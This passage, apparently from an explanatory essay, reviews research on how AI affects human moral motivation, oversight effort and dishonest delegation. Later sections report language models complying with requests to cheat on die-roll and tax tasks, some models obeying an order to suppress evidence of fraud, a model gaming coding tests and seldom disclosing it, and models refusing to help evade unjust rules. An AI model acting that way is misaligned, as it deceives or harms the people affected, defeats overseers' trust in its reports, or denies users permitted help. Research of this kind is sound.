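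A better AI can therefore leave an organisation worse off. Suppose a worker wants exactly what her employer wants and would always find the right answer on her own. If an AI that finds the answer half the time is given the final say, and effort is no harder for her than before, she puts in half as much, and between them they find the answer only 75 percent of the time. Athey and colleagues suggest that an organisation may sometimes do better with an AI that annoys its staff. Stanford's account of the model gives the example of biased hiring managers, who might read every application for the bad reason that an unbiased AI kept recommending people they didn't want to hire.

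For someone reviewing an AI's decisions, the calculation is simpler. It is worth checking a case when:

error rate × share of errors caught × weight given to the harm > cost of checking

The weight is how much the reviewer cares about preventing a wrongful decision, in the same units as the cost. In this invented example, a check always costs 2:

| What has happened | Error rate | Errors caught | Weight | Benefit of a check | Does she check? |
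|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 50 | 4 | Yes |
| The AI has improved | 2% | 80% | 50 | 0.8 | No |
| She has lost skill | 10% | 30% | 50 | 1.5 | No |
| Crowding out | 10% | 80% | 20 | 1.6 | No |

She stops checking in the last three cases, but she cares less about the harm only in the last one. A loss of skill can therefore look like a loss of motivation, since she has less reason to check if she would probably miss the error anyway. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a related danger, in which a more capable AI can lead people who are bad at spotting errors to hand over more work than they should, which lowers the quality of the result.

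To save effort, people may even accept advice they expect to be worse than their own judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who accepts an AI's answer unless working it out herself would raise her chance of being right by enough to justify the effort. For example, if she would be right 90 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent, she might accept its answer because the extra five points aren't worth an hour's work to her.

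AI assistance can also give people with no moral motivation less reason to make an effort, which crowding out can't explain. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays people only for the accuracy of their work, the cost of getting them to make any real effort grows without limit as their AI assistant approaches perfection. This is because someone who simply submits the AI's answer already earns almost the full reward.

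### Telling the two apart

The simplest test is to change one of the other terms. If the error rate goes back up to 10 percent and the reviewer knows it, she should start checking again if her weight is still 50, but not if it has fallen to 20. Researchers could also measure how large a reward she needs to start checking. At an error rate of 2 percent, she needs more than 1.2 per check if her weight is 50 and more than 1.68 if it is 20.

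Who stops making an effort also helps distinguish crowding out from saving effort. Crowding out should be strongest among people who care most, whereas saving effort should be most common among people who care least, because they are closer to the point where checking isn't worth it. At an error rate of 2 percent, a reviewer with a weight of 150 would still check, since the benefit to her is 2.4.

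Abel and colleagues found this second pattern among their fundraising volunteers. When an AI graded their messages, volunteers who were less committed to fighting food shortages spent 36 to 40 seconds less on writing, out of about five minutes. AI grading had no detectable effect on the more committed. This is some of the best evidence against simply extending crowding theory to AI, although the volunteers were writing for an AI grader, not checking an AI's decisions. Saving effort doesn't fully explain the result either. The volunteers doubted that an AI could recognise a good message, but this accounted for only about a quarter of the drop, so AI grading may also have put them off in some other way.

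In an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), teachers rated AI as less competent than a colleague but, according to PsyPost, deferred more to its overly harsh grades. Their deference is harder to explain as a way to save effort.

Economists can estimate the weight itself from people's mistakes. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied professional tennis umpires before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a system that can overrule their calls. Umpires can wrongly call a ball out or wrongly call it in. If they only paid more attention under Hawk-Eye, they should make fewer mistakes of both kinds. A shift from one kind to the other suggests that they became more concerned about avoiding one of them. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall under Hawk-Eye, but they also began calling more balls in. The economists estimate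 that umpires cared 37 percent more about wrongly calling a ball out. On close serves, their mistake rate rose by 22.9 percent, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?*

The umpires were probably worried about being corrected in public, which isn't the same as a moral concern. But their behaviour suggests that AI can change how much people care about a mistake, and in this case it made them care more. Researchers could use a similar method in a benefits office by comparing how often officers let through wrongful refusals and wrongful payments.

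### When the population changes but people don't

In Ao and Wu's model of a population that grows more selfish, people use AI agents to deal with strangers, for example to negotiate a trade. Each side can cooperate or defect, with these material payoffs:

| | The other side cooperates | The other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit, b, when both sides cooperate. If b is 4, mutual cooperation is worth 7 to them, which is better than the 5 they would get by cheating. But they can't tell who they are dealing with, and cooperating with someone who defects leaves them with nothing. They cooperate only if the chance that the other side will do the same is at least:

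κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S) = (1 − 0)/(3 + 4 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/3

Suppose a quarter of the population are conditional cooperators. Since selfish people never cooperate, the chance of meeting someone who does is at most one in four, which is below the threshold. So everyone defects and earns 1. The conditional cooperators would like to cooperate, but nobody could tell this from their behaviour.

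Now suppose a "moral AI" that can only cooperate becomes available, and everyone can see which AI the other side is using. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with a moral AI knows that it will cooperate, so she cooperates too. The first conditional cooperator to adopt this AI gains 0.75 on average, because a quarter of the time she meets another conditional cooperator and gets 7 instead of 1, and three-quarters of the time she meets a selfish person and gets 0 instead of 1.

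The gain from adopting the moral AI shrinks as more conditional cooperators adopt it, because anyone can safely cooperate with its users without adopting it. The gain disappears once half of the conditional cooperators have adopted the AI. At that point, both sides cooperate in about one encounter in twenty, whereas previously nobody cooperated.

Selfish people benefit even more. They keep an ordinary AI that lets them defect, and earn 5 whenever they meet someone with a moral AI. Their average material payoff is now 1.5, while conditional cooperators average 1.0. The conditional cooperators don't regret adopting the AI, because they value cooperation beyond its material payoff. Including that extra value, they average 1.75. But Ao and Wu assume that people with higher material payoffs become more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls.

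The share of conditional cooperators stops falling at (P − S)/(R + b − S), or one in seven. By then, they are so rare that a moral AI is no longer worth using, and everyone defects again, as they did at the start. But only 14 percent of people are now willing to cooperate, down from 25 percent. Without the AI, the share would have stayed at 25 percent, because both types were earning the same.

If a moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, it remains attractive for longer, so the share of conditional cooperators could fall slightly further. If other people can't always see which AI someone is using, the moral AI becomes less useful and the decline stops sooner.

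The outcome can be very different if people are free to refuse to deal with each other. If all users of the moral AI turn away anyone with an ordinary AI, selfish people have to adopt the moral AI to find anyone to deal with. Everyone then cooperates and earns 3, so selfish people no longer have an advantage. But Ao and Wu find other stable outcomes in which selfish people still do better, even with this freedom to refuse. Some of these can occur even when fewer than one in seven people are conditional cooperators. The outcome depends partly on what people expect everyone else to do.

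The model has no data behind it, and its central assumption is debatable. People learn their values from parents, friends and teachers as well as from whoever earns the most. The model also assumes random encounters between strangers, whereas colleagues in an office soon learn whom they can trust. If the model is right about some markets, the decline would appear as a difference between newcomers and the people they replace, so a study that followed the same individuals could miss it.

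## Why do people hand moral decisions to AI?

AI can weaken people's moral motivation or skill only if someone brings it into their moral decisions. The city made that choice for the benefits officer, but people often make it for themselves. Their reasons matter because someone who hands over a moral decision because it weighs on her has much more moral motivation to crowd out than someone who does so because she doesn't care about it.

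### What people say they want

People generally say they don't want machines to make moral decisions. The best-known evidence comes from nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). In one scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants found it less acceptable for a computer system than for a doctor to decide on the operation, even when the child recovered (2.71 against 3.43 on a five-point scale). When Bigman and Gray asked another 100 people who should decide, 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the computer.

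Participants thought of machines as unable to feel and only partly able to think, which seemed to explain much of their aversion. But giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make its decisions more acceptable. Accuracy made a bigger difference. When participants compared the doctor and the computer side by side and both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent, 72 percent chose it. A higher success rate had no effect among people who judged only one of them.

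More recent research suggests that people may even prefer an AI to enforce rules that others have already settled. In one of five studies in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a bank that had either an AI or an executive check whether it was keeping to its ethical standards. They rated the bank and its checks 5.24 out of 7 when an AI did the checking and 4.21 when an executive did, apparently because they suspected the AI less of ulterior motives. The story encouraged some of this suspicion by mentioning that the bank paid its executives according to its profits.

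All these participants were judging stories about other people's decisions. They might feel differently about a decision they had to make themselves.

### A choice between two charities

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 people a moral choice between two charity donations. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net to protect one child. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give vitamin A to seven children. Both charities protect young children from conditions that can kill them, and the charity evaluator GiveWell rates both among the best. The choice didn't affect participants' own pay. When the decision was real, the researchers carried it out for about one in ten participants.

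Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI. Others could delegate it to another participant, in which case the researchers would copy the choice of someone picked at random. Anyone who delegated would never find out which charity got the money. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. It was a neural network that they had trained on the choices of people who decided for themselves, so there was little reason to expect it to choose better than another participant.

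In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17 percent of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75 percent of those offered a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.32 percent. In a follow-up study with 592 Americans, people were no more willing to delegate to a person when the instructions stressed that this person had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. This suggests that the preference for AI didn't come from reluctance to burden someone else.

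These results conflict with Bigman and Gray's less than they might seem to. Most people in Hüholt and Szech's study kept the decision even when they could give it to an AI. The studies also offered different alternatives to the machine, a doctor in Bigman and Gray's and a stranger who knew no more than the participant in Hüholt and Szech's. The most popular option in Bigman and Gray's study, taking the AI's advice and then deciding, wasn't available in Hüholt and Szech's. So people can be more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a stranger while mostly preferring to make it themselves.

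### Were they shedding responsibility?

Hüholt and Szech suspected that people delegated to escape responsibility. To test this, they made the donation hypothetical for some participants in the second experiment. People who want to avoid responsibility should delegate more when the donation is real. Delegation to an AI was higher when the donation was real (29.74 percent) than when it was hypothetical (25.92 percent), but delegation to a person was lower (15.93 percent compared with 20.67 percent).

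Real stakes widened the gap between delegation to AI and delegation to a person from about 5 percentage points to 14, but more than half of the increase came from people becoming less willing to delegate to a person, which Hüholt and Szech hadn't predicted. They suggest that people may feel that if a human has to decide, they should do it themselves, whereas an AI offers a different way of deciding and is easier to justify. A wish to save effort doesn't explain the pattern, because delegating to a person saved just as much effort.

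People who delegated also reported less responsibility. The ratings below are out of five and combine how responsible participants felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how strongly they felt a moral duty to decide. They were calculated from Hüholt and Szech's regression results.

| | Kept the decision | Delegated it |
|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to a person | 3.97 | 3.21 |
| Could delegate to an AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |

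The difference in felt responsibility between people who kept the decision and people who delegated it was larger with an AI (1.00) than with a person (0.76). Most of the extra difference comes from people who turned the AI down, who felt more responsible than those who turned down a person. People who delegated to an AI felt only slightly less responsible than those who delegated to a person. These ratings can't show that delegating made anyone feel less responsible, since people who wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to delegate.

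Hüholt and Szech think people may also talk themselves into trusting AI. They asked all participants how much they agreed with statements such as "AI can make good moral decisions". Among people who could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among people who could delegate to a person, it was 2.47 either way. Hüholt and Szech compare this to "moral wiggle room", a term for ambiguity that lets people do what suits them and still think well of themselves. Since nobody had told participants how good the AI was, they could believe it was good enough.

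Random assignment determined who faced a real donation, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the responsibility ratings. But the effect is small, and even the higher average is below the midpoint of the scale. Participants also gave these ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have been defending their choice.

In the first experiment, participants explained their choice in their own words. Four hundred people could delegate to a person and 400 to an AI, so Hüholt and Szech's percentages convert into these numbers of people, some of whom gave more than one reason:

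| Reason for delegating | To a person (27 people) | To an AI (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It would make a better decision | 1 | 30 |
| The decision was difficult, or they had no clear preference | 14 | 22 |
| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 12 | 13 |
| They had too little information | 5 | 7 |

About as many people said they wanted to hand over responsibility to a person as to an AI. The AI was more popular mainly because 30 people expected it to decide better. They may have trusted it, but "the AI will decide better" is also a more respectable reason to give than "I didn't want to be responsible". In the second experiment, people were more willing to give responsibility as their reason when the donation was hypothetical, perhaps because they had less to be ashamed of.

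### Does an AI take the blame?

Delegating might also protect people from other people's disapproval. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, and a correct answer to one randomly chosen puzzle earned money for someone else. Participants could rely on their own answers or delegate, some to another participant and others to an algorithm programmed to make about as many mistakes as the people in the room. The recipients then set a reward or a fine of up to €4 for each possible outcome.

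Surprisingly, recipients on average gave a reward even after a wrong answer. They gave €1.30 when the machine had been wrong and €0.85 when participants had relied on themselves and been wrong. Delegating to a person made no significant difference (€0.83 compared with €0.73). Delegators received more after a machine's mistake than after a person's, but Feier and colleagues didn't test that difference directly. The difference between delegating to the machine and relying on oneself was only just statistically significant, and the experiment was small.

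The participants don't seem to have delegated to avoid blame. In the machine group, 56 percent delegated, compared with 46 percent in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made many mistakes themselves, and delegating in that case was in the recipient's interest.

A larger experiment found that selfish advice from an AI reduced people's punishment no more than selfish advice from a human. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, asked 633 Americans to judge people who could either keep a sum of money or give 40 percent of it to charity. The judges could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish each person. They spent an average of 5.41 points on someone who kept everything without any advice, compared with 4.35 points if the person had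 followed a human's advice to be selfish and 4.33 if the advice came from an AI. The judges said people were slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a human, but they didn't spend more to punish them.

Working with an AI can even increase the responsibility people take on. In four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without showing which member was at fault. Participants who imagined being on the team accepted 7 to 10 more points of responsibility, out of 100, if their teammate was an AI than if it was a human. When they judged someone else on the team, the difference was 9 to 14 points. Participants seem to have seen the AI as less free to act differently, and so held the human more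 responsible.

Other findings are mixed. Kirchkamp and Strobel found that people felt about as responsible for a decision they shared with a machine as for one they shared with a person. In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers who had a choice divided responsibility between themselves, the AI and its developer. Dong and Bocian found that people hold an AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for other people's, which looks more like making excuses.

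Some of this disagreement may come from who acted. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that in some scenarios about hacking, people put more blame on whichever party carried out the hack, whether human or AI. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, people who delegated left the act to the AI, while in Leib and colleagues' experiment, people who took advice still acted themselves. This could explain why only the delegators benefited from using a machine, but it's only a guess because the two experiments differ in so many other ways.

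Someone who expects an AI to take the blame for a decision could still be blamed for it in court. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice. About 36 percent put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and had them divide all the blame among the company that deployed the AI, the user and the victim. Blame moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

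### Caring too much or too little

Someone who hands a decision to AI to avoid a burden may care a lot about the outcome or very little. Suppose two benefits officers both let the AI decide whether a claimant gets his money. The city's records would look the same for both, even if one has lain awake over similar cases and is afraid of getting this one wrong, while the other wants to go home.

Hüholt and Szech's results give some reason to think many delegators are more like the first officer. In the second experiment, 41.0 percent of people who found the choice between the charities very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8 percent of those who found it very easy. Someone who didn't care about either charity would probably have found the choice easy. But the reasons delegators gave are less clear, because "no clear preference" could describe someone who is torn or someone who is indifferent.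 Delegators also agreed never to learn which charity got the money, perhaps to spare themselves regret or perhaps because they weren't very interested.

Delegating can be the conscientious choice. Feier and colleagues' participants tended to delegate when they doubted their own answers, and most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer when they could see that it was more likely to save the child. An officer who knows she is more lenient with claimants who remind her of her family might hand a decision to an AI because she thinks it would be fairer. People can also delegate for worse reasons, as Köbis and colleagues found when participants could profit from having an AI cheat for them, but Hüholt and Szech's participants had no money to gain.

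Researchers could separate these motives by letting people find out how good the AI is before they delegate. People who care about the outcome should want to know, and should keep the decision if the AI is poor, while people who mainly want to be rid of the decision have a reason not to look. Research on human delegates suggests that this second motive is common. When people delegate to avoid responsibility for a choice that affects someone else, they care less about whether the delegate is qualified.

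Participants in these experiments chose only once whether to delegate, so the results can't show whether delegating changes how much people care. But if people mostly hand over the decisions they find hardest, delegating could weaken their moral skill whatever their motive, because they would lose practice at the decisions that require the most skill.

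## Do people act less honestly or generously through AI?

Many people behave worse through a machine in experiments that, unlike Hüholt and Szech's, let them profit from lying or from keeping more for themselves. How much worse depends a great deal on how they instruct the machine.

### Ten rolls of a die

The most extensive evidence comes from Köbis and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments grouped into four main studies. The first two studies used a standard test of honesty in which participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning 1 cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. These sums are tiny, but other researchers have found that cheating on this task predicts fare dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

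In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program report for them. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

| Condition | What an honest participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered every roll correctly | About 95% |
| Writing rules | Told the program to report each number as rolled | About 75% |
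| Choosing training data | Picked the honest one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turned a seven-point dial all the way to "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The second study gave 801 people the same task, but anyone offered a program could turn it down. About half of these people used it, and they were about as honest as the people in the first study who had no choice about using one. So the pattern isn't limited to people who want to delegate.

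Participants in the first study were randomly assigned, so the four groups should have been equally honest at the start. The gap between 95 and 15 percent therefore implies that at least 80 percent of participants would have told the truth themselves but would not have set the dial to full accuracy.

The 15 percent figure needs some caution because it depends on the design of the dial. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so someone turning the dial at random would have looked honest 14 percent of the time. Someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy may not have thought of that as cheating. But participants weren't turning the dial at random, since between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Köbis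 and colleagues also found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the large drop in honesty doesn't depend on the dial's design.

### Why a dial might make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues attribute these results to the moral cost of explicitly asking for a lie. Someone who writes the rule "when the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. The researchers cite a real case with a similar result, in which ride-sharing algorithms given the vague goal of maximising profit urged drivers to relocate, creating an artificial shortage that pushed up fares.

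This explanation fits the results for the dial and the training data better than the results for the rules. The researchers had expected people who wrote rules to be about as honest as people who reported for themselves, since both would have to spell out the lie, but honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent. Perhaps writing a rule about what to do if the die shows a 1 feels less like lying than looking at a 1 and typing a 6. Or perhaps lying is easier when the program makes the false report. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

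Köbis and colleagues predicted that people who wanted an excuse to cheat would be keener to delegate when the program offered a better one. But in the second study, about half of participants delegated regardless of which type of program they were offered, even though they had seen how it worked. People seem to have used the excuse when they had it, but not to have sought it out. The researchers also asked participants afterwards about guilt and other moral emotions, and found no clear pattern. Moral discomfort is therefore a plausible explanation for what people did, but their answers don't confirm it.

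People can also feel less responsible when they are one of many who influence an AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants' choices served as training data for an algorithm. Participants chose selfishly more often when the data came from more people, so that each had less influence over the algorithm. This doesn't explain the die-roll results, because each participant alone decided how to instruct the program. But developers train many real systems on data from large numbers of people, who may not feel responsible for what the system learns.

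### Asking in plain language

People usually instruct today's AI systems in ordinary words. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for reporting the die rolls, once for a human and once for a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about 25 percent of these instructions asked for some cheating. That is about the same as with written rules and far less than with the dial.

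Participants were not significantly more likely to ask the chatbot to cheat than to ask the human. Other people who read the instructions without knowing which were for the chatbot saw no difference either. The researchers had predicted more cheating requests for machines, so this result counts against the idea that people feel freer to be dishonest with a machine. At least in this task, delegating the reporting seems to matter more than whether it is delegated to a human or a machine.

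The first two studies compared different ways of instructing a program, but no participant gave a human a vague goal like the one set with the dial. Managers can do this too, by setting an ambitious sales target and never asking how their staff meet it. People might cheat just as much if they could simply tell a human assistant to "prioritise profit". Köbis and colleagues argue that people can instruct machines in more ways than they can instruct other people, which is probably true, but the experiments don't show that a vague goal is more tempting when a machine carries it out.

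The fourth study replaced the die with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 percent of it to the Red Cross. This time they intended slightly more cheating when they instructed a chatbot, wanting it to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 percent when they instructed a human. Köbis and colleagues point out that even two percentage points would be a lot of money across a whole tax system. But the difference is small for a study that excluded 257 of its 993 participants because their instructions made no sense, and readers again saw no difference between instructions for humans and for chatbots.

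In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls, instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, but were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. This fits the moral-cost explanation well, because someone who picks an agent with a record of cheating never has to ask it to cheat.

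### The obedient assistant

The largest difference between humans and machines came after participants had written their instructions. The researchers recruited other people to carry them out, and paid them more for reporting what the instruction's author wanted. They also gave the instructions to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports how often each complied with instructions to cheat as much as possible, such as "please cheat for the maximum":

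| Task | Humans who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

The same dishonest request was therefore more than twice as likely to succeed with GPT-4 as with a human. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they gave humans the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, so the wording doesn't explain the difference.

In the tax task, humans and GPT-4 each declared the full income about 35 percent of the time, despite being told to declare none. But humans compromised more often, declaring part of the income in 39 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4. Many of these people apparently didn't want to defy the person they were working for but couldn't bring themselves to do everything they were told.

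AI can therefore increase dishonesty without making anyone more willing to be dishonest. Suppose the benefits officer's manager orders her staff to refuse everyone who misses a deadline. Some officers would object, and others would quietly make exceptions for people in hospital. An AI that follows the order makes no exceptions unless someone has told it to. The manager's moral motivation is the same either way, but claimants are no longer protected by officers who would object or make exceptions.

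Köbis and colleagues added warnings to try to make four models refuse requests to cheat on the die rolls. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. The warnings ranged from a general reminder about fairness and integrity to an outright ban on misreporting the rolls, and appeared either in the background instructions, which users don't see, or at the end of the user's message. All of them worked well on GPT-4. For the three newer models, cheating remained the most common response unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message.

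A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban herself. A company could add it automatically, but would have to anticipate every kind of cheating its customers might try. A general warning would be much easier to use, but it didn't work as well as the ban.

### Do newer models refuse?

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones vary widely. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times in a scenario where a chief executive tells it to suppress evidence of fraud and violence to protect the company's profits. GLM 4.7 always obeyed and DeepSeek v3.2 refused only once, while GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused consistently, although it had almost always cheated on the die rolls when asked. So a model that refuses to cover up a violent crime may still help with a small lie, which is probably what most users would ask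 for.

A user who only sets a goal also depends on whether the model will cheat without being asked. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested this with coding tasks that models could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120, and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 19 of those 103. It had never chosen the dishonest shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, so asking about its ethics beforehand would not have warned a user. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a similar spread among seven models working in teams. When a teammate said nothing for or against cheating, two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did.

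No person stood to gain in these experiments, so they don't replicate the die-roll studies. But they do suggest that 98 percent compliance is no longer a safe estimate for AI in general, because compliance varies so much with the model and the request. A model that always sided with the rules would also cause problems. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade even unjust or absurd rules, and a benefits officer looking for a way around a cruel deadline might be refused too.

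### Sharing ten dollars

Lying about a die roll costs only the experimenters money, but Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied a choice that affected another participant. Each person received $10 and decided how much of it to give to someone else. They chose the amount themselves, but could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer.

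In a study by Tontrup and Sprigman, about 35 percent of participants involved ChatGPT in a transfer of money to someone else, and they gave significantly less. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program did the same job, which helps separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of putting anything between giver and recipient. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used the AI to shift some of the responsibility onto it, which let them keep more money with less guilt.

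However, the people who used ChatGPT had chosen to, and they may have been planning to give less anyway. Suppose 35 of every 100 participants always meant to give $1 and the other 65 meant to give $3. If only the 35 use ChatGPT, because they want an excuse, its users will give $2 less than everyone else, even though it hasn't changed what anyone gives. The average gift across all 100 people will be $2.30 whether or not ChatGPT is available. A study can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who was offered ChatGPT, including those who turned it down, with everyone who was offered the ordinary program.

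One result makes this kind of self-selection less likely. Prosocial participants, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish ones. If ChatGPT had no effect, its users should have given more than the others, but they gave less. Still, a generous person who felt like keeping the money this time might have been especially keen to find an excuse. Some participants may also have involved ChatGPT out of curiosity, though it's not obvious why curious people would give less.

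People in the money-sharing game were willing to spend extra time to get an excuse, whereas people in the die-roll study were no more likely to delegate when delegating gave them a better excuse. One possible reason is that selfishness in the money-sharing game hurt another participant, while cheating in the die-roll study took 25 cents from a research budget. Keeping money from a person may cause enough guilt to make an excuse worth the extra time.

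### When a computer shares the decision

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), an earlier experiment, found a much smaller effect. Participants chose between a fair option, which paid everyone €10, and a selfish one, which paid the decision-makers €12 and the recipient €2. Some decided alone, some with another person and some with a computer. When two parties decided, the selfish option went ahead only if both chose it. The researchers programmed the computer to choose it as often as people had in earlier sessions, and told participants so.

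People who decided alone, with a computer, or with another person did not differ significantly in how often they chose selfishly or how guilty they felt, though selfish choices were least common among those who decided alone and most common among those who shared the decision with a person. People who shared the decision with a person felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a 100-point scale, than those who decided alone, and the difference was about the same for people who shared it with a computer.

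The experiment is weak evidence in either direction. With only about 61 people making the decision in each condition, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. An earlier version by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) also reported that having a machine partner strongly affected how responsible people felt, but the later paper didn't find this for the overall outcome.

The study's design may also explain why the computer made so little difference. Participants knew exactly how often it would choose the selfish option, and they still had to choose that option themselves. The setup had none of the vagueness that made the dial tempting, and the computer wasn't acting on their behalf. If the moral-cost explanation is right, a machine like this should have only a small effect.

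### Leaving a profitable mistake alone

Someone who oversees an AI can also benefit from its bad decisions without giving it any instructions. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran online experiments in which either a human could correct a machine's decisions or a machine could correct a human's. Humans overseeing the machine tended to take advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them. When the roles were reversed, people made similar decisions whether a machine or another human could correct them.

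Leaving a mistake alone may feel even less wrong than setting a dial, because the overseer doesn't have to do anything. Suppose the benefits officer's bonus depends on staying within budget, and she notices that the AI has wrongly refused a claim. She would probably never write a rule telling it to refuse that claim, but she can keep her bonus just by approving the decision like the other thirty-nine that day.

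An overseer who misses an AI's error may need more time or a clearer screen, but one who sees the error and stands to gain from it needs a reason to give up the money. Krügel and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a human decides and the machine corrects. Their results give some reason for optimism, since people behaved no differently when the corrector was a machine. But a benefits office that installed the AI to save its officers' time would lose much of that saving.

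### Lower moral cost or weaker motivation?

A participant who turns the dial to "maximize profit" may care about honesty as much as she ever did. Suppose she would feel 60 cents' worth of guilt about lying outright, but only 30 percent as much when a program does the lying. She cheats if:

gain > share of guilt felt × guilt for lying outright

She can gain at most 25 cents. If she reports the rolls herself, the guilt of lying is worth 60 cents to her, so she is honest. With the dial, the guilt is worth only 18 cents, so she cheats. She would also cheat if the dial had reduced her dislike of lying itself from 60 cents to 18. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to take the program away and see whether she is honest the next time she reports for herself.

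A lasting loss of motivation seems unlikely to explain these results. Participants used the programs for only a few minutes, and people don't usually change their values that quickly. In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, the prosocial participants were the most willing to spend time involving an AI. The researchers think they wanted to avoid guilt, which would mean they still cared.

It is harder to rule out that people cared less only while using the machine, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would still count as crowding out. A dial that runs from accuracy to profit hides the lie and also presents profit as a legitimate goal, much as the fine in Haifa may have presented lateness as something parents could buy. Köbis and colleagues changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got similar results, but these labels still mention only profit. A dial running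 from "tell the truth" to "lie for money" would be a better test, because it would still leave the details to the program but would not suggest that choosing profit is acceptable. If people were much more honest with this dial, the original labels had probably changed how they saw the task.

The tax study offers slight evidence that instructing a chatbot doesn't make people noticeably less honest when they declare their own income a few minutes later. Every participant declared income themselves, through a human and through a chatbot, in random order, and Köbis and colleagues found no sign that the order mattered. But participants wrote their instructions in plain language, which had led to far less dishonesty than the dial in the die-roll studies.

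## Does motivation stay lower after the AI is removed?

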